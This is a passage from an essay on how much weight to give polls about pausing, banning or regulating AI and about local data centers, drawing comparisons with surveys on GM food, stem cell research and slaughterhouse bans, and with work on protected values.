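Respondents who supported labels on food containing DNA probably had something in mind, unlike the people who gave opinions on the fictitious Public Affairs Act, because DNA sounds like genetic engineering and a label sounds like a cheap precaution. Their support for labels on genetically modified food may have been sincere too, but a question format that produces 80% support for a pointless label cannot show that it was. An off switch for AI also sounds like a cheap precaution against an unfamiliar technology.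 The two cases differ, however, because anyone who learns what DNA is will see that the label is pointless, whereas learning more about AI gives people no similar reason to reject an off switch.

### Adding an argument against

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. YouGov asked Americans about the idea in three wordings and found 58–61% in favor and 19–23% against. In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people a similar question and estimated that 51% of the public supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

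Rethink Priorities had deliberately made its text more neutral. One of YouGov's versions said more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders.

The opposing view does not clearly explain why support for a pause was eight or nine points lower in the later survey, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and support in that version was 60%. The neutral option is not an obvious explanation either, because about a fifth of YouGov's respondents took neither side, compared with 24% in the later survey. Other possible explanations include the number of signatories, the standing of the dissenters and differences between the two samples.

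Differences between samples may be enough to produce gaps this large. In January 2023, Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55% were in favor. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70% in favor.

Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by two to one even after respondents read that some technology leaders disagreed. But respondents read only one sentence of opposition, much less than they would hear in a campaign.

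Polls on embryonic stem cell research have varied far more. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet reviewed polls on stem cells and cloning for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2004, and found that many Americans knew little about the research and that support depended on the wording. In June 2001, pollsters for the US Catholic bishops told people that scientists would destroy live embryos to obtain the cells, and asked whether they supported spending their federal tax dollars on this. Only 24% did. The same month, ABC News and the religion website Beliefnet told people that fertility clinics had spare embryos, which couples could either discard or donate, and gave an argument on each side. In that poll, 58% supported the research.

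Both descriptions were accurate. The bishops' version emphasized that the research destroys the embryo, while the ABC version included the fact that the embryo would probably be destroyed anyway. Part of the 34-point gap may be due to the mention of taxes, since some people who accept the research would not want their taxes to fund it. Even so, people's judgment of the research seems to have depended on what they thought would otherwise happen to the embryos.

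By contrast, polls consistently found overwhelming opposition to cloning a human baby, regardless of wording. Opinion was fragile on stem cell research but robust on cloning a baby, a simple act that people could picture without an explanation. A pause on AI is closer to stem cell research, because most people need to be told what would stop and why before they can judge it.

### A ban against two different rivals

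The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll did not show whether people would choose a pause or regulated development. The AI Policy Institute's survey comes closer to showing this, because respondents had to choose one policy from each pair.

| Option with more support | Option with less support | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI: 63% | No regulation: 17% | 19% |
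| Mandatory standards: 66% | Temporary ban on more powerful AI: 21% | 13% |
| No new data centers in your community: 57% | Data centers with no AI-specific rules: 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails: 73% | Data centers with no AI-specific rules: 6% | 20% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails: 47% | No new data centers in your community: 38% | 15% |

The ban in these questions would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved they would be safe. This is a moratorium, although the institute labeled it a ban. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to it by 45.

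The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples for some comparisons, but its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list all 1,007 respondents under each pairing, so the same people answered every question in the table. At least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. At most a third of those who chose the ban over no regulation also chose it over standards. No more than 13% of the sample could have switched to "not sure", so at least 29% switched from the ban to standards.

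The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of no regulation. That seems right, and it does not mean that respondents lacked real opinions. Someone who ranks mandatory standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation third will choose the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban. The totals fit this ranking, since standards beat both alternatives and the ban beat no regulation. Random answers would have split about evenly in each pairing. The 63% is therefore good evidence that voters prefer a temporary ban to no regulation, but it is not evidence that they prefer a ban to mandatory standards.

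The result is less clear as a choice between standards and a ban, because of how the institute described the standards. It told respondents that AI models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including some that prevent AI from "evading human control". People who want a ban generally doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails, and the institute itself notes in its report that researchers consider even reliable shutdown an open problem. Respondents who believed the description were choosing between a ban and a policy that would provide the same safety while letting development continue, so it is surprising that 21% still chose the ban. It would have been fairer to tell respondents that the standards might not work.

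This may also explain an apparent contradiction in the survey. Although 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, only 21% chose the ban over standards. At least 61% therefore supported the condition on smarter-than-human AI but did not choose the ban. The two policies differ, since AI can be more powerful than today's systems without being smarter than humans. But many respondents may also have believed that the standards would satisfy their condition. If so, they want control over AI but are not committed to achieving it through a ban.

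The published wording of the pairings also mentions no costs of standards, such as slower innovation or an advantage for China, although the report says that the central questions included the counterargument to regulation. The AI Policy Institute did give arguments on both sides in other survey questions, where 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, 65% supported a formal safety review and 59% supported testing by government experts. With an opposing argument, support for standards would probably have been lower than 78% but still a majority.

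The alternative offered affected college graduates' answers more than other voters' answers. In both groups, 63% chose the ban over no regulation. When standards were the alternative, 13% of graduates and 25% of the others chose the ban. Graduates may have read the options more closely, or they may have had more faith that companies would comply with regulations. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

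Party made less difference. Among Democrats, 73% chose the ban over no regulation, compared with 56% of Republicans, but about two-thirds of each party preferred standards to a ban.

### What a data center with guardrails showed

Support for keeping data centers out of the community held up better. It fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers with no AI-specific rules to ones with guardrails, so up to two-thirds of supporters may have kept that position. This is more impressive because the guardrails were generous and could include safety requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and retraining for workers.

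The guardrails on AI did not cover electricity bills, water or noise, the reasons opponents gave Quinnipiac. It is puzzling that they moved 19% of voters when they would not change the building's main drawbacks. Some voters may object to the AI inside the building more than they could express by choosing from Quinnipiac's list of reasons. Others may have found a project with "guardrails" and "protections" more reassuring without asking what those would protect. A version of the question that offered limits on electricity prices instead would help to distinguish these explanations.

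The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that a local data center with guardrails has majority support, and the institute's report says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" one. Both claims overstate the finding because they rely on a question whose only options were a data center with guardrails, a data center without them, and "not sure". When respondents could also refuse a data center, 47% chose the one with guardrails, which is a plurality but not a majority.

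In one question, 73% chose a data center with guardrails, and in the other, 38% of the same people chose no data center at all. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the sample were counted as accepting a center in the first question but refused one when they had that option. Among Democrats, 44% refused a center and 44% accepted one.

Polls that state no alternative find opposition close to the higher figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts opposition at 61% in June and July, a few points above the 57% who refused an unregulated center. Perhaps people who hear only "data center" assume that no special rules will apply. If so, a plain question measures opposition to the data centers people expect, and officials can learn little from it about how residents would react to a better offer.

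The split changed when the question offered a different alternative. In a Morning Consult poll described in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026), 45% said the country should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, while 38% preferred to keep building them and increase the electricity supply. Stopping came out ahead even though the other option addressed a common complaint about data centers. But this question concerned construction nationwide, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

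In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported that most Americans had heard little or nothing about new data centers, and that most either saw an equal mix of good and bad in them or were not sure. People who have only one or two considerations in mind on a subject will be especially sensitive to any that a pollster supplies. Opposition has risen since then, and as residents hear more about data centers, the wording of a question should matter less.

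### The slaughterhouse surveys

People who doubt polls on AI bans sometimes point to polls on slaughterhouses. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) polled 1,094 US adults for the Sentience Institute, which also runs AIMS. Among those with an opinion, 47% agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Yet 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it, and very few Americans are vegetarians.

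Researchers at Oklahoma State thought this result outrageous, repeated the survey and got the same 47%. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that they would not be able to eat meat without slaughterhouses. About 27% said they had not, and excluding them reduced support to 34%. The true share who had misunderstood may be higher, because it is embarrassing to admit endorsing something by mistake.

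Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* (2022) describes a more thorough rewording. The think tank explained what slaughterhouses are, presented the ban as a proposal in Congress and gave an argument on each side. In a sample of 2,698, 16% supported the ban and 68% opposed it. In a separate experiment with 700 people, support was 8% among the half asked to explain their answer and 20% among the other half. The experiment was too small to establish whether explaining lowers support, since the margins of error overlap and the gap was only five points before weighting.

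The original survey and the replication differed in so many ways that the cause of the drop is uncertain. Anthis used an agree-or-disagree format, which encourages people to agree, and asked about the bans after statements about animals' ability to feel pain and discomfort with farming.

Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, offer a theory of how such an order could affect answers. They suppose that a person answers partly as an ideal self, with high principles, and partly as a common self, with everyday habits. In their model, each self adds a psychological penalty of *β*(*w* − *w̄*)², where *w* is the weight given to that self in the current answer, *w̄* reflects its weight in recent answers, and *β* measures how much the person cares about appearing consistent. If *β* is zero, earlier questions have no effect. If *β* is large, someone who has just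 expressed sympathy for animals will feel pressure to support a ban. They found only small effects when they tested this, so question order probably explains little of the drop.

The arguments probably mattered more. Respondents in the replication read that supporters of the ban believe killing animals is wrong. Few meat eaters accept that, and an argument based on cruelty might have persuaded more of them. Respondents also read that inhumane killing can be prevented without banning slaughterhouses. Like the mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey, this gave them another way to get what they wanted. Many of those who agreed with a ban in 2017 may have objected to cruelty rather than to eating meat.

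Support was higher than 16% in two local votes. In November 2024, 36% of Denver voters supported closing the city's only slaughterhouse and prohibiting new ones, according to unofficial results in Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* (2024). In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 48% voted in 2022 to ban new slaughterhouses within the city, after a campaign by people who said they had no objection to slaughterhouses elsewhere. These votes don't show how a national ban would fare, because neither measure would have stopped anyone from buying meat, but they do show that a survey about a national policy can be a poor guide to a local vote.

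There are two good reasons to expect a smaller drop for AI. One is self-interest. Most people who say they would ban slaughterhouses eat meat and would lose it under a ban, whereas supporters of a pause on more powerful AI would keep the tools they already use.

The other is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Most people believe they ought to disapprove of cruelty to animals, but there is no such agreement about AI. Rethink Priorities looked for this bias in 2023 by asking people how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. If people had been exaggerating their own fears to fit in, we would expect the second figure to be higher than the first. This is weak evidence against the bias, because people may misjudge one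 another and the question was about extinction rather than a pause.

The argument from self-interest is right about costs that people can see. Anyone who eats meat can imagine a shop without it. A long pause on AI might delay a medical treatment, but patients can't feel the loss of a treatment that nobody has invented. Support for a pause may therefore hold up in surveys partly because the costs of a pause are hard to picture, and such support would be stable without being considered. The pause questions described here did not name anything that respondents might have to give up. A closer equivalent of the question about going without meat would ask whether people would still support a pause if it meant waiting several more years for better medical treatment.

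## Whether people act on what they say

Signing a petition, giving money or switching your vote takes more than telling a pollster that you support a pause on AI, even if the extra is only a minute of typing and the loss of anonymity. Someone who gave a pollster a polite answer has little reason to do any of these things once the interview is over, so action helps to separate the views people hold from answers they made up on the spot.

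Inaction is harder to interpret. In their 1968 model of voting, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the net reward for acting as *pB* − *C* + *D*, where *B* is the person's gain from the outcome, *p* is the chance that their own act brings it about, *C* is the cost of acting, and *D* is the satisfaction of acting, for instance out of duty. Suppose a pause is worth $1,000 to a woman, and her signature has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about. Then *pB* is a tenth of a cent, too little to justify typing an email address, so she will sign only if *D* is at least about as large as *C*. Signing would show that she cares enough to find it worthwhile in itself, but not signing would be almost no evidence of how much she wants the pause.

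### A petition on AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether people act on their views of AI, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy about AI and automation and offered them real petitions on Change.org.

Respondents knew little about the technology. They were offered a small payment for correctly identifying how language models such as ChatGPT work, and 24% chose the right answer, which was that the models predict patterns. The other two options were that the models follow an elaborate set of rules and that they have developed intelligence by replicating the human brain. Random guessing would have produced 33% correct answers, so many respondents must have held a mistaken belief. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs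 within five years.

When asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, 64% said yes. A yes doesn't necessarily mean support for limits, since subsidizing AI is also intervention. One petition asked politicians to promote AI, another asked them to protect workers from it, and a third asked for both. None called for a pause or a ban.

About 43% of the sample said they would sign one of the three petitions, and about 3%, or 320 people, did. That is roughly one in 15 of those who said they would. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the one protecting workers 36% and the one promoting AI 12%.

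Some of the drop from 43% to 3% may reflect the study's design, which made signing harder than it had to be. The polling company did not allow a link to Change.org next to the question, so respondents saw it only on the final screen, when most were probably ready to leave. They had also been promised an anonymous survey, but signing meant going to a public website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers would not feel exposed. The 3% is best read as a minimum for the share who cared, and the 43% plainly overstates how many would act.

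Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the US population would amount to 6.8 million signatures, but getting that many would require putting a petition in front of every American. Real campaigns reach far fewer people. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports that several advocacy groups together gathered over 25,000 petitions against blocking state AI laws, about one for every 10,000 American adults. Such a count depends on how many people the organizers reached as well as how many agreed with them.

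### What political speeches did to demand and to signing

Before asking about policy, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents could not continue until they correctly answered questions about what they had read.

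The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with people who read no speech.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (within chance) |

The pessimistic speech persuaded people that politicians should intervene, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to sign. The balanced speech raised demand for intervention and lowered willingness to sign. Demand for intervention is therefore a poor guide to how ready people are to act, even when acting means only saying that they would sign. When the researchers re-interviewed 2,991 people about two months later, they detected no remaining effect of the speeches on policy preferences.

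The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. The pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign, and the reductions from the other two speeches were clear only in the US, where each was about 5 points. In Germany and Italy, the reductions were between 1 and 3 points and could have been due to chance. The effects are also only on people's stated willingness to sign, because the researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the speeches people had read.

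### Why parties avoided the issue

The leaders of the main parties in the three countries devoted few of their Facebook posts to AI and automation, and their parties devoted little of their most recent election programs to them. Battiston and colleagues offer several reasons. Nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI, so parties can't tell which voters to court. Center-left parties would normally answer an economic threat with redistribution, but the pessimistic speech didn't raise support for redistribution any more than the optimistic one did. Populist parties look for divisive issues, and AI did not divide people enough.

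The researchers measured division as four times the share of optimists multiplied by the share of pessimists. This index is 1 if the public splits evenly into two camps and 0 if either camp is empty. It was 0.33 for the opinions about jobs that people gave before reading a speech, and about half that for the petitions they signed. But the opinions were forecasts and the petitions were requests to politicians, so a person could expect AI to destroy jobs and still sign a balanced petition without having become more moderate.

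These reasons are plausible, but the experiment studied voters and can't show what party leaders were thinking. A simpler explanation is that leaders thought AI would win them few votes. How many votes it could win depends on its salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it.

### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

Salience was still very low two years later. For *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks respondents to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI, and that share had not risen above 1% since March. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation or the cost of living. Gallup may have recorded some worries about AI under unemployment, but that category also stood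 at 1%.

Voters gave similar answers about the midterm elections. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI was not among the issues named by at least 4%.

Few voters name AI as the biggest issue facing the country, even when it is on the list they choose from. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% picked it first and another 3% picked it second. Yet worry is common when a pollster raises the subject directly. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year.

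People can have real opinions on AI and still rank it low, because these questions make them choose between issues and something else may seem more urgent. Abortion was also named by only 1% in Gallup's September poll, though few would say Americans lack firm views on it. The low ranking does suggest that few people would choose a candidate mainly because of AI, which gives politicians little reason to act on the majorities in polls. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms.

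By November, data centers had become a campaign issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. This is compatible with Gallup's 1%, because voters can call many issues a major factor but can name only a few as the most important problem. The CBS finding is also about data centers rather than AI itself.

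In the same exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a data center in their community, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue did not outweigh party, though some may have had a Republican candidate who shared their view. CBS News says the opposition benefited Democrats, since most opponents of data centers voted for them. That doesn't establish that data centers changed anyone's vote, because Democrats were more likely to oppose them in the first place. Economic issues did more to decide the election, according to CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

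The midterms are weak evidence that voters did not care about AI, because a voter who wanted to limit it would have had trouble expressing this by choosing between the parties. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure among 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit.

### Does using AI show that people don't want limits?

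Another argument is that people can't really want to restrict AI if so many of them choose to use it. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* found that 37% of Americans use AI at least once a week for personal or leisure activities, and 27% use it that often for work.

Using a chatbot is consistent with supporting most of the limits that pollsters ask about, just as driving is consistent with supporting speed limits. Mandatory standards and a pause on more powerful systems would both leave today's chatbots running. Some people use AI at work because their employer requires it. And by Riker and Ordeshook's reasoning, someone who gave up AI in protest would lose a useful tool without slowing its development.

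The heaviest AI users don't reject limits either. In Annenberg's polling, most of them wanted the government to do more, and Quinnipiac found views of AI growing more negative while use rose. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which people used AI, saw its benefits and wanted rules but not bans.

Experimental evidence is more useful here, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) took a sample of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk from it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. People can evidently like a tool and also want more from government. But the social policies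 were not limits on AI, so this evidence is only indirect.

Heavy use does count against some claims. A person who uses a chatbot every day probably doesn't find AI repugnant. If they tell a pollster that they support a ban covering existing systems, it is reasonable to ask whether they have considered that they would lose the chatbot.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff offered a more general reason why people's behavior in a market can differ from what they want in politics. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he argued that people pursue what they want for themselves when they act as consumers, and judge what their community ought to do when they act as citizens. Sagoff asked his students about Mineral King, a California valley where Disney had planned a ski resort. Many said they would enjoy visiting the resort, but almost all thought the government had been wrong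 to approve it.

The students' answers were consistent, because what they would do if the resort existed is a separate question from whether it should exist. Similarly, someone can use the best AI model available and still think that companies should not have been free to build it.

This reasoning works when the benefit of a limit depends on what everyone does. One skier who stays home does not save a valley, and one person who cancels a chatbot subscription does not prevent a dangerous AI system. The reasoning doesn't work when people can protect themselves by acting alone. If someone says that chatbots can't be trusted with medical records and then uploads their own, their behavior casts doubt on what they said, because they could have kept their records private without any change in the law.

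Sagoff's distinction could also be misused to excuse any gap between what people say and what they do. People can state opinions as citizens without giving up much, and those opinions may be as poorly considered as any other survey answer. They are more credible if people vote for a rule that will also bind them as consumers. In 2016, about 78% of Massachusetts voters approved a law that included a ban on selling eggs from tightly confined hens, although opponents had warned that eggs would become more expensive. Most eggs Americans bought at the time came from caged hens, so purchases alone would have suggested that few people cared about the hens.

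### What shoppers did about genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food allows a more direct comparison of what people say with what they buy, because many Europeans told pollsters that they would not buy it. John Knight, a marketing researcher in New Zealand, and his colleagues tested whether shoppers would in *Acceptance of GM food* (2007). They set up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand, Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the UK. Customers could choose between fruit labeled as organic, as conventional, or as GM and free of pesticide sprays. All the fruit was conventional, and the researchers told customers so after they had chosen.

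The researchers also varied the prices. In one arrangement, the organic fruit cost 15% more than the conventional fruit, and the fruit labeled GM cost 15% less. At those prices, the fruit labeled GM took a substantial share of sales in every country, including those where polls had found strong opposition.

The stall data don't include what the same customers had told pollsters, so they can't show how many people acted against what they had said. The GM fruit was also advertised as grown without sprays. Some customers may have disliked genetic modification but disliked pesticides more, a trade-off that a simple question about GM food would not have offered them.

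CONSUMERCHOICE, an EU-funded project led from King's College London, came closer to comparing individuals' words with their actions. Its 2008 report covered ten EU countries and compared what shoppers said about GM food with records of what they bought. Some shoppers who said they avoided GM products had bought them, and the researchers concluded that survey answers were an unreliable guide to behavior in shops.

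The shoppers may not have cared much, or they may not have noticed the label. EU law required one, but it is easy to miss in the list of ingredients on a bottle of cooking oil. Supermarkets in many countries also stocked few GM products or none, so the purchases covered a narrow range of goods. Knight's stalls are better evidence on this point because their signs made the choice obvious.

The studies are better evidence of fears for personal safety than of support for a moratorium on growing GM crops. Shoppers who thought GM food was unsafe to eat could have protected themselves by not buying it, so buying it knowingly suggests that their fear was weak. But shoppers who worried about the effect of GM crops on wild plants, or about the power of seed companies, could consistently buy a cheap bottle of GM oil and still want the crops banned.

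The comparison is even weaker for AI. Knight's customers could see three kinds of fruit side by side and pay a little more to avoid the one they disliked. Companies have built AI into search engines, phones and office software, and often don't offer a version without it. No product lets a customer choose a slower pace of AI development.

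## Opposition that rests on moral conviction

Some people who oppose a technology say they would prohibit it even if it did a great deal of good. If they mean this, learning how much good a ban would prevent won't change their minds, and their preference should last as long as the conviction behind it. But people can hold a conviction all their lives without examining it, so even a lasting preference of this kind may not be a considered one.

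### Values that people refuse to trade

A protected value is one that a person says nobody should trade for any benefit. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values come from rules about how to act, so people care about what they take part in and not only about the results. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who say it is wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

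People will trade most things they value for enough of something else. A town that would give up a hectare of woodland for a clinic worth $1 million, but not for anything cheaper, values the hectare at $1 million. Someone with a protected value places an infinite value on the thing protected, because no benefit is large enough to justify even a small loss. Averaging the sums people would accept therefore fails when even one person holds a protected value. If 999 people would each accept $50 for the loss of a wood and one person would accept no sum, the average is infinite and that one person decides the matter, whereas in a referendum they would have one vote in 1,000.

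Researchers identify protected values by asking people whether something should be prohibited however great its benefits. Questions that only use moral language are not enough to identify them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measured principled opposition by asking whether autonomous weapons violate ethical norms, whether lethal ones are morally unacceptable, and whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who objects to these weapons because they might kill the wrong people could give the principled answer to all three, and still change their mind if the weapons proved more accurate than soldiers.

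### Absolute opposition to genetically modified food

Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed 859 Americans in 2013, in a sample that resembled the country in age, sex and income. They asked whether people agreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including "I do not oppose this" and a statement that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott et al. excluded 56 people who agreed with both. Of the rest, 64% were opponents, and 71% of the opponents wanted prohibition regardless of the benefits and risks. These absolute opponents were 46% of the people who remained after the exclusion.

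Excluding those 56 people removed some of the respondents who agree with whatever they read, but not those who treated "no matter how great the benefits" as a way of saying they were strongly opposed. When the same questions were asked about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% of people counted as absolute opponents, perhaps because the only benefit they thought of was cheaper tuna.

Scott et al. thought disgust was part of the explanation. Respondents read short scenes, such as one in which a woman eats tomatoes that scientists have modified to stay fresh longer, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted in general. From this and the answers on prohibition, the researchers concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not influence many opponents.

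Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein disagreed in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). In their reanalysis, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolute opponents' moral judgments as disgust did. The original paper has a similar result for the whole sample, in which support for legal restrictions was 0.55 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk, compared with 0.12 for disgust. It would be odd for beliefs about risk to predict opposition so well if the two were unrelated. But people may judge the food dangerous because it repels them, and a single survey can't establish which came first. Either way, many absolute opponents seem to have believed the food was harmful, and the question asked them to imagine that it was not.

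Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, questioned whether the emotion was disgust, since people call many things disgusting that they merely dislike. They had 130 students rate seven unpleasant scenes, such as stepping on dog poop, in two rounds three weeks apart. In one round the students rated how disgusting each scene was, and in the other they rated specific reactions, including nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second round, they gave their views on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research in what looked like an unrelated survey. The ordinary disgust ratings predicted absolute opposition, as before. Among the specific reactions, only a tendency to feel creeped out predicted it independently of the others, and a follow-up check found that students used this phrase for unease about a possible threat.

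The sample was small and came from one university, and the two teams continued to disagree. Their disagreement matters here because evidence of safety should reduce unease about an unknown threat but may not reduce disgust. If Royzman and colleagues are right, some absolute opponents are less absolute than they sound. Unease also seems a more likely response to AI than disgust, because AI is not a food.

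Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in the US, France and Germany for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, and found that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones would prohibit genetic engineering whatever the consequences. Their 2019 paper, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reports that such opponents made up 85% of everyone surveyed in France, 73% in Germany and 53% in the US. Yet many French and German customers at John Knight's roadside stalls had chosen the fruit labeled GM when it was discounted by 15%. They were not the people in the survey, but so many of them took the discount that it is hard to believe 85% of a country holds a rule against genetic engineering that no benefit could override.

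Baron and Leshner would not accept this as proof that the value is not real, because people break their own rules and regret it, and they may want public policy to follow the values they hold on reflection. This defense holds only if people have thought about those values.

### When people look for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values were overgeneralizations, as when someone agrees that all apples are red until they think of a green one. They interviewed 50 students about 13 acts. On average, students called an act unacceptable, whatever its benefits, 57% of the time. Half the students said this about using genetic engineering to raise children's IQ. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each act acceptable.

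The students found such a benefit for 53% of their absolute answers but changed only about 10% of those answers, so they often kept a rule just after describing an exception to it. Some students may have been reluctant to back down in front of the interviewer.

Others may have had a better reason. Some philosophers argue that people are so bad at recognizing real exceptions to certain rules that they should always follow them. Baron and Leshner give the example of political terrorists, who think they are serving the greater good, though in hindsight almost none of them were. An opponent of superintelligence could similarly argue that every developer will believe its own system is the safe exception, so the law should allow none. This is a considered argument for an absolute rule, though it rests on consequences.

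People compromised their protected values more in other experiments. Another 50 people, recruited online, could choose from a list of possible justifications for similar acts. They said they could not imagine any acceptable situation in 38% of cases. They accepted an act to save a human life in 30% of cases, but for economic benefits in only 11%. A poll that mentions growth or competition with China as the downside of a pause may therefore make support look firmer than one that mentions medical treatment.

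People were also less absolute when the harm was smaller or less likely. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they would for ordinary values, though they tended to think such conflicts did not happen in reality. AI could create such conflicts. If a ban delayed a treatment, someone who refuses to trade human life for anything else would have to weigh the patients against whatever the ban was protecting.

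Scott et al. tested arguments instead of counterexamples in a pilot study of 355 online workers. Some participants rated ten arguments for GM food, including the prevention of blindness among the world's poor, before answering the questions about prohibition. Of these, 29% were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first. The researchers took this as a sign that arguments do not reliably shift such opposition. But with groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the arguments could have had no effect or could have converted over a third of the absolute opponents.

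Inbar and colleagues later reported that opposition responded specifically to moral counterarguments. If so, absolute opponents can be open to argument and still consider crop yields irrelevant. A briefing that lists only the benefits and drawbacks of AI would then be a poor test of their views, because it would omit the arguments they consider relevant.

### What the strongest opponents know

In *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then quizzed them on science and genetics. Stronger opponents scored lower on the quiz but rated their understanding higher. The team found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change. A 2022 follow-up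 by Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others covered seven issues on which scientists largely agree. The strongest opponents of the consensus again generally knew the least and rated their knowledge highest.

People who think they understand a subject have little reason to learn more, so their opinions may last because nothing tests them. But the quiz measured knowledge of science, and an opponent who failed it might still know a lot about seed patents or farming. The pattern may also be more complicated. In 2023, Simone Lackner and colleagues analyzed large surveys from Europe and the US and found that overconfidence and negative attitudes to science were most common among people with intermediate knowledge, rather than those who knew least.

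AI polling offers an obvious counterpart to only half of Fernbach's pattern. Quinnipiac found the most concern among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, but it did not test what they knew. Scientific opinion on GM food also differs from scientific opinion on superintelligence. In a 2015 Pew survey that Scott et al. cite, 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Scientists have no such agreement that superintelligence would be safe, so strong opposition to it is not a sign that someone doesn't know the facts.

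### Moral opposition to AI

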